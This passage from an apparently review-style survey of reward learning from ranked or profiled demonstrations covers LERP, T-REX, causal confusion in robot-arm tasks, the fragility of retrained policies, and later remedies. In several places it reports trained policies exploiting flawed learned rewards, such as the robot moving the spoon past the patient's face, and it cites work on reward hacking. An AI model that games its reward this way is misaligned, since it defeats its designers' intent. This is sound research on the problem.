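Huo, Wang and Xu (2023), in *Learning Noise-Induced Reward Functions for Surpassing Demonstrations in Imitation Learning*, use the noise levels to change the pair loss in a method called LERP. They divide the gap between two learned returns by √(log η₁ − log η₂), where η₁ is the higher noise level and η₂ the lower. Reaching 88% confidence in the order then takes a gap of 0.97 between attempts with 95% and 75% noise, but 3.29 between attempts with 75% and 5%. They also derive a condition for beating the demonstrators that doesn't require the reward to be a weighted sum of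 features. It leads to similar advice about starting with demonstrators who leave room for improvement and recovering the reward accurately.

LERP beat the best demonstration in 9 of 12 tasks. To test whether the learned reward function extrapolated, Huo and colleagues compared learned and true returns on attempts by policies better than the demonstrators. The correlation was above 0.89 on three robots, but −0.12 on a two-legged walker and −0.62 on Hopper. On Hopper, the network therefore tended to give lower returns to better attempts, yet the trained policy's true return was 2,809, almost three times that of a policy that copied the demonstrations. Apparently, a policy can improve a long way before it reaches the region where the reward function is wrong, or it can find a different way to do well, but neither can be relied on.

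### Rewards that fit the demonstrations for the wrong reason

Tien and colleagues give the strongest evidence against relying on extrapolation. They recorded 324 attempts at each task by an expert policy that acted at random anywhere from 0% to 100% of the time. They then trained a reward network on all 52,326 pairs, with the correct order for each, and tested it on pairs from new attempts. The last two columns show how often the resulting policies completed the task:

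| Task for a robot arm | New pairs ranked correctly | Trained on the learned reward | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a patient | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

The learned reward functions gave the failing policies higher returns than the successful ones, so the fault lay in the reward functions, not in how well reinforcement learning optimized them.

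They call this causal confusion, because the network relies on something that accompanies good performance but doesn't cause it. In the feeding task, nearly all the recorded attempts brought the spoon towards the mouth from the front. The network learned that moving the spoon in that direction was good, but not that the spoon should stop at the mouth, so the trained robot moved it past the patient's face and behind the head. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, a 2024 paper on the same problem, mentions a video game in which the coin is always on the right. Agents trained by reinforcement learning can learn to run right instead of collecting the coin.

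A profile wouldn't correct such a mistake. On the recorded attempts, "move the spoon forward" and "bring the spoon to the mouth" give almost the same returns, so they give almost the same distribution and the same order. The 2020 method labels only demonstrations, so its labels can't separate two reward functions that agree on every demonstration.

LunarLander was one of the tasks where the policy failed. With 52,326 pairs, the network ranked 94% of new pairs correctly, but the policy's average true return was −747, against 179 for a policy trained on the true reward. With 7,140 pairs, the average true return was below −6,000. Haug and colleagues trained a successful lander with far fewer pairs plus a profile. The profile may have prevented the problem, but their network was also much smaller and their demonstrations were different, so comparing the two experiments can't show whether it did.

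Missing inputs caused similar failures. When the reward network in the feeding task received no information about the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way, and succeeded only 4% of the time. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without that information. The reward network may therefore need more information than the policy.

Tien and colleagues also found that accuracy on the training attempts can be misleading. In one comparison, a larger network was closer to the true reward than a smaller one on those attempts, but further from it on the trained policy's attempts. The correlations Haug and colleagues report could be misleading in the same way, except those measured on new attempts.

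HalfCheetah was a partial exception, because with enough pairs the learned reward no longer scored bad policies above good ones. The true reward on this task depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the network receives as an input. This may be why T-REX and its successors do so well there, and it makes HalfCheetah a poor guide to harder tasks.

### Training a new policy on an old reward

Many methods train the reward network and the policy together. The policy makes attempts, a judge compares them, the network learns from the comparisons, and the policy continues training. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when a new policy trains from scratch on the finished reward network.

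A HalfCheetah experiment used 2,000 comparisons per reward network and varied the original policy's training from 1 million to 8 million steps. Each setting had ten reward networks, with five new policies trained on each. With longer training, the original policies got better, but the new ones got worse.

Their explanation is that a well-trained policy produces mostly good attempts, so the network is trained on few bad or middling ones. It learns to distinguish good running from very good running, but gives poor guidance to a policy that can't run yet. Haug and colleagues gave nearly the same reason for preferring demonstrations with a wide range of skill. They also trained all their policies from scratch, so their successful lander had already passed this test.

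In a grid world with two rooms, single reward networks sometimes gave very high rewards by accident to places that the original policy rarely visited. Some new policies went there and earned almost no true reward. Averaging five networks solved this, because they seldom made the same mistake. With averaging, every new policy did at least as well as the original. Averaging would take little extra compute for networks as small as the ones in the LunarLander experiments. But McKinney and colleagues found no comparable harm from longer training in a simpler grid, so the problem depends on the task.

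### Possible remedies

More varied demonstrations help only if they include the relevant mistakes. Tien and colleagues recorded attempts ranging from random to expert, but hardly any had the spoon behind the patient's head. A few such attempts with low ratings would presumably have corrected the reward, but someone would have had to anticipate the mistake to include them.

Asking for new labels during training avoids this because the judge sees what the policy does. Tien and colleagues tried it with ten new attempts in each of 50 rounds. The policy still performed badly, even though the reward network still predicted comparisons well.

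A later method, described in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), had more success. It uses feedback to correct an imperfect reward function. Policies trained from scratch on the corrected rewards were near-optimal in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. In the glucose task, however, performance deteriorated when training lasted much longer than it had during the repair, so the paper recommends training for the same number of steps.

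Profile matching is awkward to use with new attempts because the expert would have to revise the profile after every round. Adding ratings or ordered pairs would be easier, since these apply to individual attempts and remain valid when the set grows.

A third remedy is to limit how far the policy can move from the demonstrations. Tien and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise behaviour unlike the demonstrations and subtracted a penalty for it from the reward. This didn't help at any of the four penalty strengths they tried, and the policy also learned to exploit the classifier's mistakes. *TROFI* (2025) allows no new attempts at all, using T-REX to add rewards to a fixed set of recordings and training the policy only on those. Under either approach, a policy that has to stay close to the demonstrations can still combine their best parts, but has little chance to discover anything new.

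### Results from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still often use T-REX and D-REX as points of comparison, but have recently been less optimistic about them. *SPLASH! Sample-efficient Preference-based inverse reinforcement learning for Long-horizon Adversarial tasks* (2025) notes that different sections of a long task may not be comparable, which makes it hard to learn a reward from ranked clips. In LunarLander tests by Shah and colleagues (2025), T-REX did far worse than the human pilots it learned from.

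Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran the most recent test with mixed demonstrations, in *Imitating the Imperfect*. They assume that every demonstrator acts optimally some of the time, and that better demonstrators do so more often. The method doesn't need these proportions as input. A network first learns to predict which demonstrator produced each action. Actions typical of the better demonstrators then get high scores, and the method uses those scores to update its estimate of each demonstrator's skill. The policy trains on the scores, while the method keeps correcting them using the policy's own attempts.

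In one test, the demonstrators acted optimally between 5% and 15% of the time. The method still did about as well as methods trained only on the optimal actions, so its policies presumably far exceeded every individual demonstrator. But it improves on them by picking out good actions they already showed. Real novices may never show the best action in some situations, in which case the method cannot pick it out.

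The method also can't tell by itself which group of actions is the good one, because swapping the two groups explains the data equally well. A symmetric profile has the same ambiguity and a similar solution. Pan and colleagues need as little as one answer from an expert.

It is well established that a trained policy can exceed the best demonstration in some simulated robot tasks and video games, mostly with labels generated by a program. But this is unreliable on tasks with many goals or misleading features. For rewards learned from a profile, the only evidence is the slight improvement on LunarLander in 2020.
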